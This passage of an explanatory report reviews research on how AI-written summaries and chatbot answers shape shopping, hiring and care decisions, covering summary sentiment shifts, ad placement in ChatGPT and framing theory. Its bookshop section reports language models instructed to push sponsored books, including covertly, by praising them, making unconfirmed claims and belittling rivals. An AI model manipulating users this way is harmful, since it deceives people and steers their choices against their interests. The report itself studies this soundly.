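| Average | 22.4% | 30.5% | 11.8% | 8.5% |

In the published results, which average these figures over both kinds of text, sentiment changed in 26.42 percent of cases and primacy appeared in 10.12 percent. The first version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reported 21.86 and 5.94 percent. It covered only the first four models in the table, and the averages rose when the researchers added Qwen and Gemma at a reviewer's request. UC San Diego's own news release, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, gives 26.5 percent as the figure for reviews, but that is the average for reviews and interviews together. The figure for reviews alone is about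 22 percent.

The direction of the changes matters more to a shopper than their number. In the first version's breakdown of four models, between two-thirds and four-fifths of the altered review summaries ended up neutral. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which affected 6 to 7 percent of review summaries for three of the models and 21 percent for Phi-3. Only about 4 percent of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* instead describes the models as leaning positive. The shift from positive to neutral may partly reflect the sample, because a set with many positive reviews gives a model more praise to tone down.

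A single label can be debatable, as one example in the paper shows. A reviewer calls a Samsung tablet fun and useful and praises its apps, then complains about storage, battery and connection problems and decides to return it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. The summary keeps some of the praise, lists the faults and ends with the return. It is harsher than the review, but a shopper who wants to know whether this customer was satisfied could reasonably prefer it.

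The labels also contain mistakes. When Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini on 500 reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92 percent of the time. If it made independent mistakes on a review and its summary at that rate, about 15 percent of pairs would seem to change sentiment even if none did, which is roughly the rate for three of the six models. The mistakes are probably not independent, since a summary repeats much of its review, so the true share of false alarms should be lower, but nobody has measured it. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025) reworded 1,000 real sentences in a positive or negative light and compared how people and eleven models rated the sentiment. The GPT models matched people least, which is another reason for caution about the choice of judge.

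Sentiment is also only a rough measure of framing. A summary that drops a complaint about price and keeps one about battery life may be just as negative but put off different buyers. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) instead uses a jury of three OpenAI models to decide whether summaries of BBC news articles present their subject from a particular angle. This method could detect changes in emphasis that don't affect sentiment, though it still relies on models to evaluate model-written text.

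The evidence on primacy fits earlier work better. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites a study in which researchers sorted tweets by dialect before a model summarised them, and the summaries favoured whichever group came first. The size of the effect in the UC San Diego data is less certain. The reviewers objected that the 0.05 threshold was arbitrary and that the score did not account for the end of the text. Alessa and colleagues replied that the difference between the beginning and middle was statistically significant for every model, but conceded that the threshold was a rule of thumb.

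Neither measure has a human baseline. People who summarise a long review also pick out some points and soften others, and one reviewer asked whether they do so any less than the models. The researchers answered that using human summarisers isn't realistic at this scale. That is true of shopping sites, but it doesn't establish whether 26 percent is high.

The reviews were also unusually long, averaging about 1,600 words, because the researchers chose the longest ones that would fit. The models summarised them one at a time, whereas a shopping site usually condenses many short reviews into a paragraph, which involves different choices about what to keep.

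All six models are from 2025 or earlier, and most are small, so the percentages can't be applied to the assistants people use now. More recent work suggests that current models still have related weaknesses. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, on questions such as which magnesium supplement is best. The web articles the models drew on used 19 influence techniques known from advertising and communication research, and this framing affected the product rankings of all seven models. The study measured models' rankings, not shoppers' choices, so it doesn't update the 26 percent. It does mean that slanted wording can enter an answer from the source as well as from the model's own summarising.

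Alessa and colleagues also used news stories to test models for factual errors. They asked whether a described event had happened, sometimes giving the true description and sometimes its negation. The widely quoted result is that models "hallucinate" on 60.33 percent of questions about events after their training. This figure equals the average rate at which three small models rejected true stories, including Phi-3, which rejected 91 percent because it answered "false" to nearly everything. The same models also rejected about 55 percent of true stories from before their training ended, so recent events were only part of the difficulty. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reported the 60 percent as applying to questions about the products, although that test involved only news stories.

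### The buying experiment

Alessa and colleagues tested whether a summary that changes a review's sentiment affects people's buying decisions. They used summaries in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review of a product, such as a headset, headlamp or radio, into a positive one. According to UC San Diego, 70 people took part, and the researchers chose examples with extreme changes. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for those who read the original reviews. They would also pay 4.5 percent more.

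The paper's abstract and much of the coverage describe this result as "32% more likely", but the increase from 52 to 84 percent is 32 percentage points, or about 60 percent in relative terms.

Accounts of the task differ. The university says participants read either reviews or summaries and then said whether they would buy the product. ScienceBlog says they chose between two manufacturers of the same kind of product, such as a kettle or a water filter, with a positively altered summary for one and a text in the original tone for the other. If they had to pick one of the two, 52 percent is close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The 84 percent would then measure which of the two products people preferred, but not how many wanted to buy that kind of product at all.

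The sample of 70 people is small, but each person evidently made several decisions. Alessa and colleagues' test statistic is consistent with roughly 700 decisions, or ten per person. Their test treats these decisions as independent, although one trusting participant could account for ten of them, so the result is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests. An effect of some size is still very likely because the gap is large.

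The cause is less clear. The summaries differed from the reviews in sentiment, but they were also shorter and tidier, and a shopper may find any product more appealing after reading a clear paragraph than after a rambling complaint. The study could have distinguished these explanations by giving a third group summaries that kept the reviewer's verdict.

The two groups also received different information. Someone who reads that a headlamp is bright and good for camping, and never learns that the reviewer disliked it, has a good reason to buy it. In the disease problem, by contrast, people reacted differently to the same facts. So the experiment is strong evidence that people act on a summary that misrepresents its source, but weak evidence that wording alone affects their choices.

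The 32-point effect also can't be combined with the 26 percent to mean that a quarter of AI summaries raise sales by 32 points, because most of the changes were of other kinds. If 4 percent of review summaries turn positive, as in the first version of the paper, and each has the full 32-point effect while all others have none, purchases would rise by about 1.3 points on average (0.04 × 32). Summaries that tone down praise would probably lower that average, perhaps below zero. Even if the average effect is small, the effect on shoppers who read one of the misleading summaries could be large.

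People's stated intentions may also differ from what they buy. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, a set of research slides, reports dealer appointments and actual purchases for review summaries that gave either only positive points or both sides. A label disclosing AI authorship led to more appointments but fewer purchases when the summary gave both sides, and to fewer appointments but more purchases when it gave only positive points. Wording that attracts people at the first step may therefore not help close the sale, and an experiment that only asks people whether they would buy can't detect the difference.

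### Attempts to keep summaries faithful

Alessa and colleagues also tried 18 ways to reduce the problems they had measured. Some changed the instructions to the model, others split up or reordered the source, and others changed how the model chose words as it wrote. These are the results of the main methods for Llama-3-8B on Amazon reviews.

| Method | What it does | Sentiment changed | Primacy |
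|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Weighted summaries | Summarises the beginning, middle and end separately, at about equal length | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Mirostat decoding | Adjusts randomness to keep the text about equally predictable throughout | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Sentence shuffling | Puts the source's sentences in random order | 21.2% | 11.5% |
| Weighted token decoding | Makes negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |
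| Self-awareness prompt | Tells the model to cover everything and keep the sentiment | 15.2% | 22.9% |

The best result for sentiment is an improvement of 0.9 points, or nine reviews in a thousand, which could easily be chance. Every method made the primacy score worse, including the one that gives each third of the source its own share of the summary. Yet all five methods brought the summaries closer to the source as a whole. This combination is odd, and it may be due as much to how primacy is scored as to the methods.

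Weighted token decoding changed sentiment least often, but it would be risky for a shopping site. Suppressing negative words can push a complaint towards praise, and in the human experiment that kind of change made people want to buy.

The most useful method for the news questions was having the model label its confidence as high or low. Researchers counted a model as correct only if it classified a true story as true and its negated version as false. On recent news, Phi-3's score rose from 8 to 29 percent and the smaller Llama model's from 15 to 23 percent, while the larger Llama model's fell from 21 to 19 percent. No method worked across all the models and problems.

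The study measures neutrality by how faithful the text is to its source, which suits a single customer's review better than an hour-long interview. The editor handling the paper's peer review similarly objected to the researchers' claim that all parts of an interview are equally valid, writing that if they were, there would be no point in summarising.

### Emphasis in search results and care records

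There is better experimental evidence for emphasis framing than the buying study. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health issues. Some people saw an AI summary that stressed benefits, some saw one that stressed harms, and a control group saw no summary. The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance.

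AI summaries that stressed benefits made readers' attitudes more favorable by about 0.25 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Summaries that stressed harms made attitudes less favorable by about 0.27. Comparing the two groups is more useful, since both read an AI summary and only its emphasis differed. Their attitudes were about half a standard deviation apart, which is a substantial effect for one paragraph.

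People's intentions changed less. They differed by about 0.3 standard deviations between the two emphases, and only the summaries about harms had a clear effect on their own. The same was true of support for public policies. Xu and colleagues did not record what people actually did, so the effect on choices could be even smaller.

Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the issue and on those who trusted AI more. A payroll manager who asks an assistant because they don't know the market would probably resemble these people, but this is a guess because health policy differs from payroll software.

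Alessa suggested in the university's release that biased summaries could have a much more extreme effect when the stakes are high. But people may read more carefully when a mistake would be serious, so this needs testing. Social care is a good place to test it, because care workers use language models to condense long case notes, and local authorities rely partly on those notes to learn what people need and allocate services accordingly.

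In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took the records of 617 older people from a London local authority and made a copy of each with the person's gender swapped. Four models summarised both versions, producing nearly 30,000 pairs of summaries. Because the two records in a pair differed only in gender, a consistent difference between their summaries had to come from how the model handled gender.

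Google's Gemma showed the largest differences. Its summaries of men used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often, and it tended to leave out women's needs or describe them more mildly. In one pair, it described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and an otherwise identical woman as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of Rickman's measures, so the problem depends on the model, and a council could test for it before buying one.

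Rickman measured only text, and no care worker read the summaries or decided on anyone's care, so the study doesn't show that women would receive less care. The concern is still reasonable, because a person whose summary leaves out a need is less likely to get help with it unless somebody checks the full record. An experiment that gave care workers one summary from each pair and asked them to allocate hours of care would answer much of the question.

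### Wording before a recommendation

Wording can also affect a decision indirectly, by making a reader more receptive to a recommendation that follows. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) models this mathematically by extending Bayesian persuasion, a standard model in economics. In Bayesian persuasion, a sender, such as a seller, knows something that a receiver, such as a buyer, doesn't. The sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal. The receiver knows this rule, updates their belief using Bayes' rule, and then does what seems best.

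Suppose a product is good with probability 0.3, and the reader will buy it if they believe it has at least a 0.5 chance of being good. With no further information, the reader doesn't buy. A seller who recommends only good products makes a sale 30 percent of the time. The seller can sell more often by also recommending some bad products, as long as the reader still believes a recommended product has at least a 0.5 chance of being good.

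If the seller recommends every good product and a share q of bad ones, the reader's belief after a recommendation is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

This equals 0.5 when q is 3/7, or about 43 percent. The seller then recommends the product in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 percent of cases, and the reader buys each time. Half of these purchases are good, as the reader expects, so the seller has exploited the reader's willingness to buy at even odds without deceiving the reader about those odds.

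Dütting and colleagues add a stage before this. The seller first chooses some wording, such as a slogan, before knowing whether the particular product is good. The wording therefore contains no evidence about that product, but it shifts the reader's prior, the belief they hold before the recommendation arrives. Say that it lifts the prior from 0.3 to 0.4. The reader's belief after a recommendation is now

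0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6q)

and this stays at 0.5 until q reaches 2/3. The seller can recommend two-thirds of the bad products. The true share of good products is still 0.3, so sales rise to 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/3, or about 77 percent. Only 0.3 / 0.767 of the purchases, about 39 percent, are good.

| Reader's prior after the wording | Bad products recommended | Readers who buy | Purchases that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
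| 0.3 (accurate) | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 77% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 30% |

At a prior of 0.4, the wording alone doesn't lead the reader to buy, because 0.4 is below the 0.5 threshold for buying. An experiment that showed people the slogan and then asked whether they would buy might therefore find no effect. The effect appears only when the recommendation follows. The reader then believes that half of the recommended products are good, despite reasoning correctly after the first step.

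If the seller can't change the recommendation rule, a small change in wording can have a very large effect or none. Suppose the rule is to recommend every good product and half of the bad ones. If the reader's prior belief that a product is good is 0.30, a recommendation raises it to only 0.46, and nobody buys. If different wording raises the prior to one-third, a recommendation raises it to 0.5, which is enough for readers to buy. A shift of just over three percentage points in the prior therefore increases sales from zero to 65 percent. Dütting and colleagues prove that jumps like this are typical when the rule is fixed and at least one of its messages could accompany any product, good or bad. When the seller can adjust the rule along with the wording, sales change smoothly.

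With a fixed rule, a tiny error in estimating how readers will interpret a phrase can ruin a prediction of its effect. Finding the best wording is also computationally hard in general, even for a seller who knows exactly how each phrase changes readers' beliefs. Dütting and colleagues show that choosing the wording and the rule together is easier, which suggests that a company controlling both has an advantage over one that controls only the text.

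The result depends on wording changing beliefs, and there is some evidence that it does so in people. Dütting and colleagues cite experiments in which players cooperated at different rates depending on whether the same game was called the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game", apparently because the name changed what they expected of each other. The disease problem is harder to fit into the model because the students knew all the probabilities. The wording seems to have changed how they valued the outcomes rather than what they believed would happen.

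Dütting and colleagues ran their own test with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, using a clothing brand's slogans as the wording and its discounts as the signals. The models' tasks included estimating how customers would react to each slogan, and no customers took part. The test shows that software can search for persuasive combinations of slogans and discounts, but not that these would persuade anyone.

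The model also applies only when the sender wants a particular outcome and has settled on a rule. A vendor's sales chatbot that promotes the vendor's products could fit, but a general assistant that happens to describe product B warmly doesn't, because nobody has coordinated its wording with its recommendations. Its wording could still raise a manager's prior from 0.3 to 0.4 by accident, which would help any vendor whose recommendation the manager read next.

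## Order, emphasis and recommendation

The text of an answer can make payroll product B stand out from A and C by listing it first, describing it at greater length or more warmly, or recommending that the manager buy it. Many answers do all three, but each method probably affects the reader differently.

Order affects choices mainly through attention. If a manager reads from the top and buys the first product that looks good enough, the order determines which acceptable product they buy. Order can also change what the manager believes about the products. People are used to rankings with the best entry at the top, so they may take a product's place in the list as a judgement of its quality even if the order is random.

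A text can emphasize one option by describing it at greater length. If it has four sentences about B and one each about A and C, the manager has more to notice about B and more reasons to buy it. A and C also seem weaker, although a fuller description might have shown them to be just as good.

A recommendation influences a manager mainly by being believed. A manager who trusts the assistant can adopt the conclusion "B is the best fit for you" without comparing prices or features. This saves time when the assistant has good grounds for its advice, but when it doesn't, the manager has skipped the comparison that might have revealed this.

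### An experiment with 2,012 readers

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, compared placement with active promotion in an online bookshop that they built for the purpose. They recruited 2,012 Americans who read e-books at least one or two days a week. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, and picked one to receive afterwards. (Participants eventually got the book's price in cash instead, but neither they nor the researchers knew this until the data were in.)

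The software selected a random fifth of the books it showed and secretly marked them as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore, on average, as good and relevant as the rest, and someone picking at random would choose a sponsored one 20 percent of the time.

Some participants used an ordinary search page, which showed ten results at a time with the two sponsored ones at the top. The others talked to a chatbot, which found the five closest matches to each request, one of them sponsored, and showed them in a swipeable row. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro or one of two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. The researchers assigned the model at random, and all five had similar effects.

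| Condition | Treatment of the sponsored books | People who chose one |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Top of each page of results | 22.4% |
| Chat placement | First in the row, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Active persuasion | First in the row, and the model had instructions to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Persuasion with disclosure | As in active persuasion, plus a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
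| Hidden persuasion | As in active persuasion, plus instructions to conceal the intent | 40.7% |

Position alone had little effect. The 22.4 percent share under search placement could easily be chance. The 26.8 percent share under chat placement is higher than random picking would produce, but the difference between chat and search is small enough to be chance. But if first place in the chatbot's row really raises a book's share from 20 to 26.8 percent, its publisher sells a third more copies, which is well worth paying for. Position could also matter more in a longer list, or for products that are harder to judge than a novel with a cover and a blurb.

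Under active persuasion, a sponsored book was about six times as likely to be chosen as the average unsponsored one, compared with about one and a half times under chat placement. Both conditions displayed the same share of sponsored books, so the difference is in the second term of the two-stage formula, the choice from a given set.

The experiment doesn't separate emphasis from recommendation, because it didn't restrict how the models persuaded readers. A model could praise a sponsored book, say little about the others, tell the reader which one to take, or do all of these over several messages. The 34-point difference between chat placement and active persuasion is the combined effect of these tactics.

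### What the models wrote

Salvi and colleagues searched the transcripts for what made the persuasion effective. They defined eleven strategies, six for promoting a book and five for criticising one. Three newer models then labelled every description, and a strategy counted as present only if all three agreed. The models' labels closely matched those of two human coders on a test sample.

Under active persuasion, the models almost always used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books and rarely did for the others, a difference of 96 percentage points. They also cited popularity more often for sponsored books (by 33 points) and more often made claims about a book's reception that the catalogue couldn't confirm (by 43 points). Claims that contradicted the catalogue, such as an inflated rating or an invented award, were rare and 3 points more common for sponsored books. When told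 to hide their intent, the models kept the same general approach but toned it down.

| Difference in treatment | Active persuasion | Hidden persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the reader's own tastes, more often for sponsored books | 65 points | 33 points |
| Caveats and warnings, more often for the other books | 55 points | 38 points |
| Flat, minimal descriptions, more often for the other books | 42 points | 8 points |
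| Extra words for each sponsored book | 67 | 29 |

Techniques that diminished the alternatives were the best predictors of a sponsored choice. With the other strategies held constant, a conversation in which the model attached caveats to every unsponsored book and to no sponsored ones was about 21 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than one that treated both kinds alike. The difference was 19 points for describing the unsponsored books flatly and 12 for linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. Superlatives did not predict the choice, probably because the models used them so consistently that their use hardly varied.

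These are correlations, since the models decided when to use each strategy. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that a hesitant reader might both prompt more caveats and be easier to persuade. But the difference between active and hidden persuasion shrinks from 20.5 points to 8.8 when the analysis accounts for the strategies, so the milder text probably explains much of the weaker effect.

If underselling the rivals matters this much, it will be hard to detect. "A thriller set in Norway" is an accurate description of a book, and it puts the book at a disadvantage only when it appears beside a paragraph on why another thriller is exactly what this reader has been looking for.

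### Labels and detection

The warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points, from 61.2 to 55.5 percent. Salvi and colleagues had predicted a reduction, but this one wasn't statistically significant. The plausible range runs from a reduction of about 15 points to an increase of about 4, so labels may help somewhat or not at all. Even a 15-point reduction would leave about 46 percent of people choosing a sponsored book, far more than under chat placement. The comparison is also between two rounds of the experiment, in January and February 2026, whose participants may have differed slightly.

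The labels were meant as a warning, but they didn't change the arguments the models generated. Some models even produced text that presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed nothing scored zero. They then chose between keeping their book and taking a $1 bonus. Finally, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again between the book and the cash.

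| Condition | Average detection score | Kept the book | Change after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 2.9% | 33% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 3.6% | 30% | −3.2 points |
| Active persuasion | 17.9% | 38% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with disclosure | 35.1% | 39% | −5.0 points |
| Hidden persuasion | 9.5% | 38% | about −5 points |

Most people did not notice the persuasion. Only 22.3 percent of those in the active persuasion group reported any bias, but the books they named were sponsored 80 percent of the time. In the hidden persuasion group, 14.6 percent reported bias. For anyone who regards covertness as a mark of manipulation, hidden persuasion is the most worrying of the five conditions, because it still moved choices by about 14 points compared with chat placement.

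The score of 35.1 percent in the disclosure group doesn't mean that two-thirds of people overlooked the labels. Someone who saw a label but still thought the chatbot's advice was fair, and so reported no bias, would also score zero. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people registered the labels without connecting them to the way the chatbot was arguing.

### Satisfaction with the choice

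The differences between groups in how many people kept their book could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created real conviction, since people who had only been pressured would have readily taken the cash. That conclusion may be too strong, because more than 60 percent of every group preferred one dollar to a book that sold for over seven on average, so most participants weren't very attached to their choice, persuaded or not. The figures also cover everyone in a group, including people who had chosen an unsponsored book.

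In the experiment, steering didn't make people noticeably less content. This may be because the sponsored books were chosen at random, so a reader steered to one got a book about as suitable as the others on offer. Real advertisers choose what to promote, and may well promote the product with the highest margin. We can't tell from the experiment whether buyers would be equally content with a worse or more expensive product.

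Learning about the sponsorship led about one in seven of those who had kept their book to give it up, a net drop of 5 points from 38 percent. The drop was just as large among people who had seen warnings and labels from the start. The explanation at the end presented the study as research on manipulation by AI, so these people may have learned more from it than from the labels, or simply felt they ought to object.

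Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in a real shop. Participants weren't spending their own money, the task took about eleven minutes, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. A payroll manager, by contrast, can read reviews, ask the firm's accountant and request a demonstration. On the other hand, a real advertiser could match products to people instead of promoting them at random, and people may trust an assistant they have used for months more than a chatbot they are using for the first time.

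### Assistants without instructions to sell

The models in the bookshop study promoted certain books because the researchers told them to. This shows what a company could do with an assistant, but it doesn't show that ordinary assistants push people towards anything.

*The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment with real purchases. Each of 265 people received 15 euros to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and kept whatever they didn't spend. One group used standard online search. The others had help from ordinary ChatGPT, ordinary Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT customised to steer them towards more expensive products within the budget.

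People who used an assistant spent more than those who searched, even when the assistant had no instructions to steer them. The customised version had the largest effect, which Zac and Gal report as an average increase of more than one euro, or about 7 percent of the budget. The shoppers did not get clothes with better Amazon ratings for the extra money.

Zac and Gal offer two explanations. Amazon's search tends to favour best sellers, whereas the assistants drew attention to established brands, which often cost more. The assistants' language also contributed, mainly in the customised version, which used slightly warmer and more emotional wording. In one exchange about a plain black T-shirt, the chatbot wrote that a more expensive one "might save you in the long run".

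For the unmodified assistants, the brands they named may matter more than what they wrote about them. This would fit the lists Malthouse and colleagues collected, in which models tended to name expensive brands of drills and jackets. So the study only partly answers the objection to the bookshop experiment. Ordinary assistants can raise spending without anyone intending it, but the study found little sign that they argue for particular products the way the instructed models did.

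The participants who used AI trusted it less than the search group trusted their tool, and found the task harder, but spent more. Greater trust therefore can't explain the higher spending. People who found the task tiresome may have given up sooner on finding a cheaper option, though the study didn't test this.

The evidence is fairly thin. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 66 people, which makes an average difference of a euro or less hard to measure precisely. Amazon ratings are also a crude guide to quality, especially for clothes, where fit and durability matter. And a budget of 15 euros doesn't leave much room to overspend, so we can't tell from this result whether someone with 1,500 euros would spend 100 euros more or only one.

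### Recommendations between job candidates

A recommendation can also change a choice without a sales conversation. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five resumes and pick three people to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable and served as an attention check. Anyone who picked three of the four qualified applicants had to choose two from one racial group and one from the other.

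The researchers generated the AI recommendations themselves to control how biased they were. For the moderate level of bias, they used the average preferences that three real language models showed when ranking similar resumes. They also tested the reverse of that bias, and severe versions that recommended only White applicants or only the others. These are the results for the better-paid occupations.

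| AI recommendations | Share favouring White applicants | Estimated chance that participants favoured White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

People showed almost no preference without biased advice, but when the advice was biased, they reproduced a moderate bias nearly exactly and followed a severe one about 90 percent of the time. In the lower-paid occupations, they favoured White applicants 85 percent of the time when the AI recommended only White applicants, and 14 percent when it recommended none. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that the slightly weaker response to severe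 bias may mean some people noticed it and resisted, but too few to cancel it out.

A low opinion of the AI's advice didn't reliably stop people from being influenced by it. Among participants who rated the recommendations as poor, the chance of favouring White applicants for a well-paid job still fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-White applicants. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant hardly changed their choices when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, but their choices shifted by about 49 points when the bias contradicted those stereotypes. These comparisons were exploratory, and participants gave their opinions of the recommendations after making their choices.

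The task gave people little reason to disagree with the AI. The qualified applicants were equally good and participants had to favour one group, so using the recommendation to break the tie was sensible in any single round. The harm appears only across many rounds, when participants keep choosing the same group. The AI never recommended the unsuitable applicant, so we can't tell from the study how often people would follow clearly bad advice. The resumes were also written by AI, most participants were not experienced recruiters, and they had only four minutes to review five resumes, although real screening is often about as quick.

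Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious links between race and status. They were up to 13 percent more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. Task order had a significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, so taking the test first is worth studying further but isn't an established remedy.

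The payroll manager is in a somewhat similar position. If A, B and C all look respectable and the manager has one free afternoon, a line recommending B may decide the choice even if it gives no reasons. If B costs twice as much as A, the manager has an obvious reason to question the recommendation, and neither the hiring experiment nor the bookshop shows how much influence it would still have.

### Paid placement in late 2026

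OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By August 11 it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI shows the ads to adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. Business accounts don't have ads, so a payroll manager would see them only when using a personal account on one of those two plans.

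OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a labelled ad below the answer, separate from it. OpenAI selects the ad using the current conversation and, if the user has left personalisation on, past chats and saved memories. In February the company wrote that when several advertisers were eligible, it would show the most relevant ad first. The help page now lists advertisers' bids as a factor alongside relevance.

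OpenAI states that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that they run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers can't shape or rank what the model writes. By default the model has no access to the ad, although a user can share it with ChatGPT and ask about it. If this description is accurate, the ads resemble the bookshop's placement conditions much more than its persuasion conditions, and the 61 percent figure is not a suitable estimate of their effect.

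Ads can still affect a decision in a way that the bookshop experiment didn't measure. The sponsored books were already on display, whereas an ad can add an option that the answer left out. If ChatGPT names A, B and C and an ad for D appears underneath, D may enter the manager's consideration set just as the comparison begins. That could be useful if D is a good product that the model tends to omit. But it also lets a vendor buy a place that it would otherwise have lost to rivals with more customers, better reviews or a stronger reputation.

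In March, OpenAI reported that the ads did not affect its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. OpenAI has an obvious interest in these findings, and neither shows whether the ads changed what people bought. The bookshop experiment shows that people can be content with a choice without knowing that someone steered it.

*OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its ad rules four times between March and August, when it allowed some health and finance advertisers. OpenAI's help page still rules out political ads and ads next to conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. In October, *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reported a test of ads that appear while ChatGPT is processing a request, when the user has nothing else to read. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And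 Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how the ad system uses its own language model to interpret what a user wants over several messages and to run the auction.

Google shows ads inside AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and inside AI Mode, its conversational version of search. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) covers a count of these ads during the holiday shopping season. Google also appears to be planning ads for the Gemini app. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reported on December 7 that Google DeepMind was hiring an engineering director to develop them and planned to match ads to clues from several messages in a chat.

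OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of the answers applies only to ChatGPT. A shop or software vendor can still build its own assistant and tell the model to promote particular products, much as Salvi and colleagues did.

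## What is compared with what, and on which attributes

A comparison can steer a choice even when it doesn't promote any option. Suppose the payroll manager asks an assistant to compare three products and gets a table with A, B and C in the rows and price, tax filing and support hours in the columns. The table determines which products appear next to each other and which attributes the manager compares them on. Either can change what the manager buys, even if every entry in the table is correct.

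### Judging an option alone or beside another

People see options side by side in joint evaluation and one at a time in separate evaluation. Christopher Hsee, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996) that the two can produce opposite rankings. He asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary with $10 to $50 to spend. One group saw two dictionaries and named a price for each, while two other groups saw only one of them. *Read the Sequences*, a collection of essays on reasoning, gives the average prices.

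| | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover, otherwise like new |
| Average price when seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Average price when seen together | $19 | $27 |

A torn cover is easy to recognize as a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. Students who saw only one dictionary therefore relied mainly on the condition of its cover. Those who saw both could compare the numbers of entries, so they gave that attribute more weight. Hsee hypothesizes that attributes that are hard to judge alone matter more in joint evaluation, and attributes that are easy to judge alone matter less.

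The difference between $24 and $20 could be chance, but the side-by-side preference and the overall reversal were clear. In a second study, 112 students said what salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had better grades, and the other had written more programs in the language the job required. According to *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), students who saw only one candidate offered an average of $32,700 to the one with better grades and $26,800 to the one with more experience. Students who saw both offered an average of $31,200 to the first and $33,200 to the second. This time the difference between the separate groups was clear and the side-by-side difference could be chance, so the two studies support each other fairly well.

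Separate evaluation can even hide that one option is clearly better. Hsee (1998) found that when people saw only one dinner set, they judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The larger set was better, since its owner could throw the broken pieces away. The preference reversed when people saw both sets.

A manager who asks an assistant about one payroll product at a time is closer to evaluating the products separately than one who asks for a table. The two managers might buy different products after reading the same facts. We can only guess how much their choices would differ, because these experiments used questionnaires in the 1990s, and someone in a chat can scroll back to an earlier answer.

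A text can also make a number meaningful without showing a second option. In an example from Hsee and colleagues, two applicants have test scores of 610 and 590. An admissions officer who believes the average is 500 will think both scores are good, while one who believes it is 600 will think one is good and the other bad. Similarly, the payroll manager can't easily judge a nine-hour wait for support on its own. The assistant could truthfully add that the average wait is twelve hours, which makes nine look like a strength, or that the fastest vendor replies within one hour, which makes it look like a weakness.

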